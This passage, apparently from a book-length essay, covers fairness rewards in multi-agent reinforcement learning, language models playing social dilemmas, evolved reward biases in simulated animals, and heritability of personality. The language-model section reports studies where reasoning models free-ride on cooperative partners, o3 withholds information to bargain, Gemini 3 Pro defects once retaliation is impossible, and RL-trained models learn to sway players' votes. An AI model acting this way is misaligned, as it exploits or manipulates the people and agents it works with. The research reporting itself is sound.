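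Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The term with α is a penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The term with β is a penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

Suppose one of five agents has earned 12 and the other four have earned 2 each. If the leader has only the guilt term, it loses (0.05/4) × 4 × 10 = 0.5. If the others have only the envy term, each loses (5/4) × 10 = 12.5, which leaves an internal reward of 2 − 12.5 = −10.5.

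In a game that lasts many steps, agents rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would make them look unequal almost every time one ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

They tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if agents remove waste from a separate body of water. Agents get no reward for cleaning, and each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent does best if it stays in the field and eats while the others clean, but if they all stay in the field, no apples grow.

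In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The chance of regrowth in each step is 5 percent with at least three apples close by, 2 percent with two, 0.5 percent with one and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

Selfish agents did badly in both games. The two penalties helped in different places:

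| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement when all five agents had it | Small improvement |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent |

In Cleanup, an agent with the guilt term can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others. Envy gives an agent no extra reason to clean. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two cleaned regularly.

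In Harvest, the envious agents used fines. In the earlier example, suppose an envious agent has earned 2 and then fines the leader. Its earnings fall to 1, but it no longer envies the leader, only the three agents who are now 1 ahead of it. This envy subtracts (5/4) × 3 = 3.75, so the agent's internal reward rises from −10.5 to −2.75. A selfish agent would just have lost 1 by fining the leader. The fines taught greedy harvesters to hold back, but they also consumed a large part of what the group earned.

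Guilt depends on how the others behave. If all five agents defect, they earn about the same, so none receives a guilt penalty. A defector's penalty grows with the number of cooperators it out-earns. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt can therefore maintain cooperation where early learning produces several cooperators, as in Cleanup, but not where it produces defectors, as in Harvest. For the same reason, selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, and guilt works only if most of the group has it.

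### Why the penalty has to come immediately

A greedy harvester gets its apples immediately and suffers the damage much later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple lost 300 steps from now counts for about 0.05 of an apple. The learner also has to work out which of its many actions caused the damage, even though four other agents were harvesting too.

The inequality penalty comes long before the field is empty. An agent that takes more than its share gets ahead of the others immediately, so it soon incurs a guilt penalty or a fine. The agent can learn to hold back without ever connecting taking too much with the empty field. Hughes and colleagues call this an early warning system.

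They tested the idea by delaying the penalties. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. Apart from discounting, a delay barely changes the total penalty, so an agent that could trace distant consequences should have behaved much as before. This is good evidence that the timing of the penalty mattered as well as its size.

Like the foragers' recency reward, the penalties make up for a limit of the learner but also change which policy is best. Even an agent with perfect foresight might leave the cleaning to others if it cared only about its own apples. The change of goal is clearer in a separate test, where an agent with the guilt term pressed a button that gave its own uneaten apples to another agent, although this could only reduce what it ate. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, though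 they gained nothing from it.

Researchers are still working on the weaknesses of this approach. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes recent fairness rewards that allow for differences between agents. Its own goal is for an agent learning only from its own reward to keep up cooperation without letting others exploit it. Lerer and Peysakhovich's earlier answer was to learn one cooperative and one defecting policy and switch between them according to the partner's behaviour.

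### Language models that write the players

Information about inequality can help even when it isn't part of the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to play Gathering and Cleanup. The language model revised its program three times, each time after ten copies of it had played together. It was always told to maximise the average reward per agent. In one condition, the model received only that average after each round. In the other, it also received measures such as how equal the earnings were and how long the resources lasted.

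In Cleanup, the extra measures raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude. According to Gallego, they helped because they distinguish two possible causes of a low average. With too few cleaners, the apples run out early, and with too many, the cleaners give up a lot of reward while others eat. Much like KataGo's map of who owned each point on the Go board, the extra measures helped with learning without changing the goal.

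In Gathering, the extra measures barely changed the scores, but the programs Gallego inspected used different strategies. With the average alone, the models wrote elaborate combat routines, whereas with the extra measures they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked.

This doesn't contradict the finding that larger networks fire more. All ten players ran the same program, and the language model's task was to raise their average, so it had no rival to exploit and attacks only wasted time. Each condition had only three runs, and the Cleanup results overlapped between conditions for both models.

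### Reasoning models that give less

Language models can also play social dilemmas directly. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common pool. The game doubles the pool and splits it equally. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets only 50 back from that contribution, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200.

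Li and Shirado compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 single-round trials of this public goods game and of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Public goods: ordinary | Public goods: reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma: ordinary | Prisoner's Dilemma: reasoning |
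|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

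The comparison doesn't isolate capacity, so this result may not repeat the one in Gathering, where more capable agents learned that acting selfishly earns more. Because the two models in each pair came out at similar times, Li and Shirado assume they share most of their training. But the reasoning models had further reinforcement learning, which may have changed their dispositions, and they also do more computation per answer. Unlike the agents in Gathering, none of the models learned to play from the points it earned. The instructions also didn't tell the models to earn as many points as possible.

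In another test, Li and Shirado kept the network fixed and varied how much reasoning it wrote before choosing. When they asked GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. The content of the steps may matter as much as their number. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", although self-interest was not mentioned in the game's rules.

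Other comparisons within a single model give mixed results. Extended thinking made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game in which they could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. As in Li and Shirado's tests, the o1 models often contributed little or nothing. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 of 20 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort average comes from a single run, in which most contributions were large but nearly a third were close to zero.

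*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each cooperated at almost the same rate with and without thinking. OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's became much more cooperative. Some of the range may come from differences in opponents, since the smaller models also played one another while the frontier models played only fixed strategies.

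An average rate of cooperation can also hide different strategies. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10.

### Understanding the game, or failing to

Reasoning may make models more sensitive to a game's payoffs, which can also favour cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a harmony game, which resembles a social dilemma except that cooperating is also best for the individual. Reasoning models almost always cooperated in this game, while earlier work had found that ordinary models often failed to distinguish it from a social dilemma.

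But a model can also treat a harmless situation as a contest. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave language models a shared task in which they lost nothing by passing on information. OpenAI's o3 often withheld information to bargain with, although the task had no market. GPT-4.1-mini rarely did this but still performed poorly because it lacked the skill for the task. As with the wolves that hunted alone, a low cooperation score could mean that an agent chose not to cooperate or that it couldn't.

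Seeing more of a game's history can also make agents cooperate less. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as models saw more history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21 percent when it saw 80. Replacing most of the real history with invented rounds of cooperation largely restored cooperation in the one game where the paper tested this, so the decline came from the record of past defections rather than the length of the text.

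Written reasoning often made this worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in one game when it answered directly, but only 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues chose this game because it showed the largest effect. In the other three games, Llama cooperated fully even with reasoning.

They then trained another model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 percent in that game, and also rose in the other three. Brief training on one way of reasoning changed the model's later behavior, as it did when worked Countdown solutions taught Llama to backtrack. But 98 percent of the chosen examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

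Training language models directly on rewards can also change how they behave towards others. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models trained on games such as Avalon, where some players have secret roles, became good at working out those roles and predicting other players' decisions. They learned to influence other players' votes when the reward explicitly included that influence.

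## Simulated animals whose sense of reward evolves

In the apple-sharing games, researchers chose the weights of the envy and guilt penalties by hand. In some biological models, natural selection sets such weights instead. Each simulated animal inherits an internal reward and learns its behaviour from scratch. The number of offspring it leaves depends on its fitness, meaning what it actually gains from its behaviour. As in the foragers' optimal reward problem, the most successful reward need not measure fitness accurately, but in these models the other animals are learning too.

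### Learning how much to invest

Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, modelled animals that share a project, as two parents do when they raise their young. A group stays together for life and plays many rounds. In each round, every member chooses an investment a. All members get the same benefit, which depends on the group's average investment ā, and each pays for its own investment. With the paper's parameter values for pairs,

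benefit = 1 + 4ā − ā²

cost = a + a²/2 − qa

where q is the animal's quality. Investing is cheaper for animals of higher quality.

The animals know nobody's quality, including their own. Each has a usual investment θ (theta) and an expected reward. In every round it invests an amount close to θ, and then adjusts θ by

0.002 × (reward − expected reward) × (a − θ)/0.05²

If an animal that usually invests 0.75 tries 0.80 and gets 0.01 more than it expected, it raises its usual investment by 0.0004. Over many rounds, these small corrections move it towards the investment that currently brings the best return.

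Two animals that both have a quality of 0.5 settle at investments of about 0.75 each. At that point, a little more investment takes 1 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 per unit from the investor's payoff and adds (4 − 2 × 0.75)/2 = 1.25 per unit in benefit. The benefit is divided by 2 because one animal's investment raises the average by only half as much. Neither animal can gain by changing only its own investment, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which two fully informed players play once. Each earns about 2.78. Both would earn about 3.04 if they invested 1.17 each, but a learner responds only to its own share of the benefit.

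The animals play many rounds, though, and a partner eventually reacts. If one animal cuts its investment to 0.375 while its partner stays at 0.75, its earnings fall to 2.68. The partner then gradually learns to invest 0.875, and the first animal's earnings rise to 2.85. But the learning rule scores an investment by the reward in the same round, so the cut seems worse and the animal abandons it long before the partner has adjusted.

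Leimar and McNamara built this short-sightedness into the model by treating each round as a separate episode, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. They defend the assumption with findings from animal psychology. Pavlov found that animals usually connect two events only if little time passes between them. Exceptions, such as learning to avoid a food that later causes illness, seem to be special adaptations.

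### A cost that feels too high

In the evolutionary version, each animal also inherits a bias d and learns as if its quality were q + d. With d at −0.5, every unit of investment feels 0.5 more costly than it is. Fitness still depends on the true cost. For two animals with a true quality of 0.5, the equations give these results:

| | Investments | Fitness payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither biased** | 0.75 each | 2.78 each |
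| **One biased** | 0.375 (biased), 0.875 (unbiased) | 2.85 (biased), 2.29 (unbiased) |
| **Both biased** | 0.5 each | 2.38 each |

In the middle row, the average investment is 0.625, so one more unit gives its investor a benefit of (4 − 2 × 0.625)/2 = 1.375. The biased animal feels a cost of 1 + 0.375 − 0 = 1.375 for that unit, and the unbiased one feels a cost of 1 + 0.875 − 0.5 = 1.375, so neither has a reason to change its investment. Each receives a total benefit of 3.11. Subtracting their true costs, 0.26 and 0.82, gives the payoffs in the table.

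When the partner is unbiased, the bias raises its bearer's payoff by 0.07 and lowers the partner's by 0.49. The bearer benefits with either kind of partner, receiving 2.85 instead of 2.78 with an unbiased one and 2.38 instead of 2.29 with a biased one. Yet two biased animals receive only 2.38 each, while two unbiased animals receive 2.78 each. The four payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which having the bias corresponds to defecting, although no animal chooses to have it.

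Selection doesn't reduce the animals' investment to zero, because the partner makes up only a third of what a biased animal holds back. A very strong bias therefore loses more in benefits than it saves in costs. For pairs, the balance is at a bias of −0.6 + 0.2 × the pair's average quality, or −0.5 in the example. Leimar and McNamara simulated a population of pairs whose qualities ranged from 0 to 1. They predicted an average bias of −0.50, and −0.49 evolved. The bias couldn't fit every pair exactly, because an animal inherits its bias before it has a partner.

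The bias weakens toward zero as groups grow. With the same parameters and an average quality of 0.5, the equations give a bias of about −0.35 for groups of three and −0.19 for groups of five. In a larger group, the others make up a smaller part of one member's shortfall, and each unit they add brings that member less. Solitary investors evolved no bias on average, since they had nobody to make up for their shortfall.

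### Repairing a limit and exploiting a partner

Leimar and McNamara describe the bias as compensation for the limits of learning, which is correct but incomplete. An unbiased animal that could foresee its partner's response would invest about 0.41 and earn 2.85, the same to two decimal places as the short-sighted animal with the bias. But the bias raises its bearer's payoff only because the partner learns. If the partner always invested 0.75, the bias would lower that payoff from 2.78 to 2.70.

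The short-sighted forager's recency reward worked without such a partner, and a planner with enough foresight didn't need it. In the investment game, foresight would also make the bias unnecessary, but the animal would still hold back because doing so benefits it. The effects of this kind of bias therefore may not disappear as agents become more capable.

Fear of predators mainly makes up for a limit on learning, because an animal can't learn from being eaten. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates prey and predators that are born, find food, reproduce and die. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and inherits only the weights of its parent's reward function, with slight changes. These weights determine how rewarding it is to eat, to move, and to see prey or predators nearby.

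In three of five runs, most prey evolved to find the sight of a predator unpleasant. In the other two, most prey found predators attractive, but they also found the company of other prey strongly rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups replaced individual flight as a defence. In one run the population split into two lineages. One formed larger groups. The other had more isolated animals that turned away from predators more sharply, and it eventually became the larger lineage. Prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company when predators had wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch.

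Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that drained an animal's energy but rarely killed it outright. In all five runs in which the population survived, the animals evolved a liking for pitfalls, probably because uneaten food collected around them. This fits the idea that an inherited fear is most useful when an animal might not survive long enough to learn from experience, but doesn't establish it, because the pitfalls also differed from predators in staying still and never growing in number.

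### Making others back down

*Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) looked for exploitation in games with only two actions, one of which is better for the other players. In the hawk–dove game, two animals contest an item worth 2. A hawk takes it from a dove, and two doves have an equal chance of getting it. Two hawks fight for it, and the loser's injury counts as −4. A hawk therefore averages 2 against a dove and −1 against another hawk, while a dove averages 1 against another dove and 0 against a hawk.

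In a group of five hawks and five doves, each hawk can meet four other hawks and five doves, so it averages (4 × −1 + 5 × 2)/9 = 0.67. Each dove averages (5 × 0 + 4 × 1)/9 = 0.44. A dove that switched would face five hawks and four doves and average only 0.33. Animals that learn from accurate rewards settle into roughly this division, in which none would gain by switching but the hawks are better off.

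Each animal would therefore benefit if others learned to play dove. McNamara and colleagues let the animals inherit a number α that multiplies how valuable the contested item feels but doesn't change how bad an injury feels. In an otherwise unbiased group, an animal with α above 1 plays hawk more often. The others get hurt more when they play hawk, so they learn to play dove. The biased animal sometimes fights when yielding would be better for it at that moment, but it gains more later from opponents that back down. It doesn't need to understand what others think or even recognise them.

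Economists study a similar advantage in games where a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The leader can choose a move that would be a mistake if the follower's move were fixed. Here the biased animal is the leader, and the unbiased learners are the followers.

When α could evolve, it rose well above 1 in small groups. Animals then no longer gained more by playing hawk than by playing dove, and most would have gained slightly more in an average contest by playing dove. But if an animal had yielded more often, the others would have learned to play hawk more often. The population's average fitness fell, as it does in the investment game when both partners are biased.

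The same happened in two foraging games. In one, animals can feed alone or crowd around a shared source, and they came to overvalue food from the shared source. In the other, the producer–scrounger game, producers search for food and scroungers join producers that have found some. Animals came to overvalue scrounged food. In all three games the bias was close to zero in groups of 50, where one animal hardly affects what the others learn.

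The smallest producer–scrounger groups, with three or four members, were an exception. Animals in these groups evolved to undervalue scrounged food, with an average α below 0.75. The game has no stable division into producers and scroungers in groups this small, so the argument from the hawk–dove example doesn't apply.

### When a bias in either direction pays

In those games one action is more selfish than the other, which seems to explain the direction of the bias. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) showed that biases can be advantageous without such an asymmetry. In its first example, five animals each choose between two actions, and each animal's payoff is the number of others that chose the other action. If everyone chooses at random, each averages 2. If one animal always takes the second action and the other four learn,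 the four adjust until both actions give them the same average payoff, which happens when they take the second action a third of the time. The animal that doesn't learn then averages 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67.

The four learners still average 2 in this example, so an animal can take advantage of others' learning without harming them. An animal that always took the first action would have done equally well, because the advantage comes from being predictable.

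McNamara and colleagues then simulated animals with one of two learning rules. Animals with the simpler rule kept a separate value estimate for each action and could inherit a bias in how rewarding each action felt. The others, like the investors, used an actor–critic rule. They adjusted a preference between the actions and could inherit a starting preference.

In a game with two identical feeding patches, both kinds of bias evolved towards an average of zero. Yet an animal with no bias did worse than one that favoured one patch, whichever it was. Selection therefore pushed individuals away from the average, which biologists call disruptive selection.

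In the producer–scrounger game, the average bias shifted towards scrounging under both learning rules. With separate value estimates, the stable bias made food feel about 11 percent more rewarding when an animal scrounged it than when it found the food itself. With the actor–critic rule, the animals started with a strong preference for scrounging. Here too, individuals that differed from the average did better, but this effect was very weak in the hawk–dove game.

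When the simulated animals reproduced asexually, so that offspring did not blend their parents' traits, distinct types evolved in the producer–scrounger game. Under the simpler rule, one type liked scrounging, one liked producing, and one had little bias either way. Under the actor–critic rule, only two types evolved, one that started out scrounging and one with little initial preference. Animals with little bias can fill whichever role is free, which helps them in a group with many committed scroungers.

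It is unclear how much of this difference came from the learning rule, because the two versions also differed in what evolved (a reward in one and a starting preference in the other) and in how long the animals learned (400 rounds with the simpler rule and 100 with the actor–critic rule). Both versions favoured scrounging, which is stronger evidence than the difference between them and suggests that the direction of the bias depends more on the game than on how the animals learn.

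Learning also affected how fighting ability evolved. Ability settled at a single best level when behaviour was fixed, but when the animals learned, poor fighters with a compensating advantage elsewhere could invade the population, and they soon learned to avoid playing hawk.

### Liking a partner's success

Some of the rewards that evolve in these models are not selfish. In *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2017), pairs of simulated animals play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An animal that cooperates lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount, b. Each animal inherits four numbers, one for each possible outcome of a round, that determine how good or bad that outcome feels. It repeats actions that feel good and avoids those that feel bad, so a pair can settle permanently on an outcome only if it feels good to both animals.

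An animal that likes every outcome except being exploited can settle on mutual cooperation with a partner of its own kind. With a partner that is rewarded only when it defects, the animal settles on mutual defection. The animals that disliked only being exploited were the most common type in the simulations when b was only slightly larger than c. Purely selfish rewards were also successful, and they dominated when a game lasted just 10 rounds instead of 150, because the more cooperative animals didn't have time to learn to defect against a selfish partner.

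An animal that likes mutual cooperation may only like its own share of the gains. Dridi and Akçay therefore ran another set of simulations in which the internal reward combined both animals' payoffs, with weights that could evolve. When the ratio of b to c was low, the animals came to dislike their partner's gains and also inequality, which Hughes and colleagues' agents disliked too. Above a certain ratio, they evolved a positive weight on the product of the two payoffs, so a partner's success was more rewarding when the animal itself was doing well.

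Even then, mutual cooperation did not become more common. Mutual defection became rarer, but more pairs ended up with one animal cooperating and the other defecting. An evolved liking for others' gains therefore does not guarantee that two learners will coordinate.

A learner can also use a partner's adjustments to benefit them both. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that adjust a whole strategy, including how often to cooperate after the partner has defected. Selfish learners keep a change if it raises their own long-run payoff. The paper introduces an alternative learner that tries to raise the pair's total payoff when both players earn about the same, and otherwise tries to reduce the difference.

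When b was 2 and c was 1, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 percent of runs. When the fairer learner replaced one of them, most pairs cooperated. The fairer learner responds to its partner in ways that make cooperation profitable, so the selfish partner learns to cooperate for its own gain. This wouldn't work in the investment game, because an animal that invests more teaches its partner to invest less.

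Selection favoured selfish learning when learners had made fewer than about 20 attempts to improve their strategies before selection acted. With about 60 attempts, the fairer learners took over completely. They did not take over in games where two selfish learners already reached the highest total payoff. Only these two learning rules competed, so the study shows that selfish learning can lose, but not that evolution would produce this particular alternative.

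### What the models can tell us about real animals

These models show that selection can distort an animal's sense of reward under stated conditions, but observing behaviour in the wild can't easily establish whether it has done so in a particular species. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017, *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*) watched five subpopulations of great tits at a feeding task. Within four weeks the birds had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept to their roles over three years. Slower learners were more likely to scrounge.

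Either inherited biases or learning alone could produce such a division. *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks* (Leimar, Dall and colleagues, 2022) simulated foragers with identical traits and accurate rewards, and many still specialised. They specialised faster when each had only a few neighbours. The paper also cites experiments in which birds kept their roles in a stable flock but tended to change them in a new one. This suggests that the birds learned their roles, though they could also have a mild inherited bias.

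We also can't tell from behaviour which feeling evolved. An investing animal would hold back in the same way if it overestimated what it loses by investing or underestimated its own ability, and a hawk might overvalue food or treat injury as less serious than it is. The learning rules are also simplified. Leimar and colleagues warn that actor–critic learners may develop unrealistically fixed preferences, because they take longer than real animals to adapt when the better option changes.

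A better test would pair an animal with a partner that doesn't learn. In the investment model, when the partner always invests 0.75, an unbiased animal of quality 0.5 also invests 0.75, while one with a bias of −0.5 invests only about 0.42 and does worse as a result. But the experimenter would have to know how much investing actually reduces an animal's number of offspring.

McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money, not knowing that their opponents were fixed computer programs. They would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, both against a generous program and against an extortionate one that always kept the larger share. Cooperation against the generous program rose from about 31 percent in the first three rounds to 85 percent in the last three, but against the extortionate one it ended at 33 percent. The participants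 were evidently responding to something besides their own earnings, and the difference disappeared when they knew they were playing a computer. The experiment can't show whether they inherited that concern for fairness or learned it from other people.

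## Inherited drives, human personality and the design of an AI's values

A concern for fairness could also be both inherited and learned, if inherited drives lead people to learn it. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, explains much of human personality this way. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he argues that people acquire their beliefs, goals and preferences by a process like reinforcement learning. They start life with random guesses about the world and what is worth doing, while their genes set the reward function and the machinery that learns from it.

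Byrnes thinks that if people learn their personalities from an inherited reward function, adult personality would depend on genes and hardly at all on upbringing, as evidence suggests. That evidence can seem to conflict with the idea that personality is learned, because one might expect whoever controls a child's rewards to shape the adult.

### How a learned habit can be heritable

Suppose a child keeps an estimate of how enjoyable an evening in company is, and after each evening moves it a tenth of the way towards what the evening actually felt like. Two children have encouraging parents and start with an estimate of 0.8. The first child's innate reward for company is 1, and the second's is −1. After n evenings, the second child's estimate is

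−1 + 1.8 × 0.9ⁿ

It falls below zero after six evenings. After thirty, it is −0.92 and the first child's is 0.99. Experience has overwritten the parents' influence, just as it overwrites a Q-learner's starting values. If the two reward functions differ because of genes, the second child's dislike of parties is both learned and heritable.

Byrnes argues that learning continues after childhood and that parents do not control the reward itself. If he were wrong about either, parents could still have a lasting influence on their children's adult personalities. Adults change jobs, cities and friends, so they keep trying new behaviours and stick with the ones they find rewarding. He points out that the effects of parenting style fade as children grow up and that public opinion on gay marriage has shifted across whole societies, though some of that shift comes from younger people replacing older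 ones. Adults with clinical depression also lose interest in things they have enjoyed since childhood, which suggests that old habits need continuing reward.

Parents have limited control over a child's rewards. They can praise the child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding might get that reward 3,000 times a day, always for the defiant thought itself. Byrnes compares parents to people hired to play Go against a version of AlphaZero that learns only from those games. The players affect what it learns, but it learns to exploit their mistakes rather than to imitate them or do what they want. To teach it a favourite move, they would have to start losing on purpose whenever it played that move, which would have no effect in games it was already winning.

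The argument has an important gap, which Byrnes discusses in the longer *Heritability* (2025), because experience can correct only the guesses that people test. A child who starts with an estimate of −0.8 and never goes out won't discover that company is worth 1. By adulthood, almost everyone has tried being dishonest or vain, but many people never try needlework. Parents can therefore have a lasting effect by making an unusual option familiar. For example, someone who grew up in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult.

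A few other effects of childhood also last. People keep their childhood accents, perhaps because part of the brain nearly stops learning, and childhood phobias can persist. Upbringing strongly affects which political party Americans identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are. Byrnes suggests that people pick a party early and then find a place within it that suits them.

### Chess programs with slightly different rewards

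Neither essay discusses optimal play, but Byrnes has elsewhere described an imaginary species of chess programs that are identical except for their inherited reward functions. One program gets a reward of 1 for checkmate. Another also gets 0.1 for each enemy piece on the right side of the final board, while a third loses 0.2 for each pawn it captures. Each program learns by playing 40 million games against itself.

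Byrnes expects two adults with the same reward function to play very similarly, even in details such as when they draw out the enemy bishop, because both have learned to maximise it well. But he expects no simple relation between the reward and such habits. Many programs would draw out the bishop for unrelated reasons, and a small change to the reward might remove the habit.

These rewards favour different moves even under perfect play, which is effect (a) from the first section. So Byrnes's example doesn't depend on the programs falling short of optimal play. Falling short would weaken his prediction about twins, because if learning depended on the random seed as much as it did for Henderson and colleagues' robots, twin programs could turn out quite different.

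### What twin studies measure

Identical human twins offer a rough test, since they have nearly the same genes but different chance experiences. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that comes from genetic differences. The classic estimate compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genetic variation. Let A be the share due to genes whose effects simply add up, and C the share due to growing up in the same home. Then

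similarity of identical twins = A + C

similarity of fraternal twins = A/2 + C

where similarity means the correlation between twins. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, A is 0.5 and C is 0. The remaining 0.5 covers everything that makes twins from one home differ, including measurement error, luck and random events in biological development.

According to Byrnes's 2025 essay, most adult traits in rich countries roughly follow this pattern. He also cites a 1990 study by Bouchard and colleagues, in which identical twins who grew up apart had personalities almost as similar as those of twins who grew up together. This result is striking for a learning theory because the twins raised apart got different training from their different homes. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves plenty of room for differences that neither genes nor the home explains.

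A heritable trait need not be fixed, or even biological in the usual sense. Divorce, for example, is heritable, although it depends heavily on culture. Conversely, genes determine that people grow two arms, but the number of arms has low heritability because most of the variation comes from accidents. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer stresses that heritability describes a trait in a particular population, so it can change with time and place.

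Genes may also affect people by changing how others treat them. Suppose strong-willed children provoke stricter parenting, and strict parenting makes them anxious as adults. In a twin study, that anxiety would count as genetic because the child's genes led to the strict parenting. This is called gene–environment correlation, and it means high heritability doesn't rule out a causal role for parents. High heritability does suggest that differences in parenting that don't start with the child have little lasting effect.

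Critics of twin studies also object that people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. Researchers have checked this with twins whose parents were wrong about which kind they were, and the results broadly support the method. Adoption studies lead to similar conclusions, but agencies don't place babies at random, and most adoptive homes fall within an ordinary middle-class range. We can therefore learn little from these studies about the effects of severe neglect, poverty or a kind of parenting that hardly anyone has tried.

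### Lower estimates from DNA

Geneticists can also look for the genes directly. As *Missing Heritability* (2025) explains, early searches for single genes with large effects mostly failed. Researchers then turned to thousands of variants that might each explain 0.1 or 0.01 percent of the variation, and added up their effects to get a polygenic score. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), twin studies attribute at least 50 percent of the variation in most traits to genes, while molecular studies usually find genes that account for only 10 to 20 percent.

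Genetic scores often predict even less within families. A score for years of education accounted for 13 percent of the variation among unrelated people, but only 3 percent after researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. Much of its predictive power had come from the correlation between parents' genes and the home they provide. For height, the same correction lowered the figure only from 34 to 28 percent. Education is unusual because even adoption studies find that the home affects it, and many people decide about college while living with their parents. For personality, the scores account for less than 5 percent of the variation even before this correction.

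Byrnes attributes most of the gap for personality to combinations of genes. Suppose serious sports injuries require both a taste for thrills and fragile bones, and 1,000 gene variants affect each. That makes a million pairs of variants, each with an effect too small for any existing study to detect. Identical twins share all these pairs but other siblings share few, so they should be much less alike.

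Neuroticism shows this drop. In one large study, identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49 and ordinary siblings at 0.07 to 0.14. With values of 0.45 and 0.10, the equations above give C = −0.25, which is impossible for a share of variation. Now leave out the home and let N be the share due to combinations. Siblings share at most a quarter of N, so

A + N = 0.45

A/2 + kN = 0.10, with k between 0 and ¼

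A is at most 0.20, which it reaches when k is 0. Even a perfect polygenic score, which adds up the effects of single variants, could therefore account for only 20 percent of the variation, though genes as a whole account for 45 percent. The chess programs would show the same pattern, since a sibling with half of another program's unusual rewards might play quite differently from it.

This calculation assumes that identical twins are more alike only because of their genes, but their surroundings could contribute too. *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* discusses genes that matter only in certain homes, such as a mutation that causes an allergy only in families that serve peanuts. Identical twins raised in the same home will both have the allergy or both lack it, so a twin study counts the effect as genetic. Among unrelated people, many carriers never develop the allergy,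 so a polygenic score largely misses it. One reply is that adoption studies should expose such cases because they separate genes from homes, yet they give figures similar to those from twin studies.

Other geneticists object that direct searches for non-additive effects have found little. Byrnes answers that most of those searches covered traits like height, where he doesn't expect such effects, and couldn't have detected a million tiny ones. That makes his explanation hard to confirm or refute. Whole-genome sequencing, which also reads rare variants, was supposed to settle the wider argument, but in December 2025 the two sides still disagreed about which of them the results supported.

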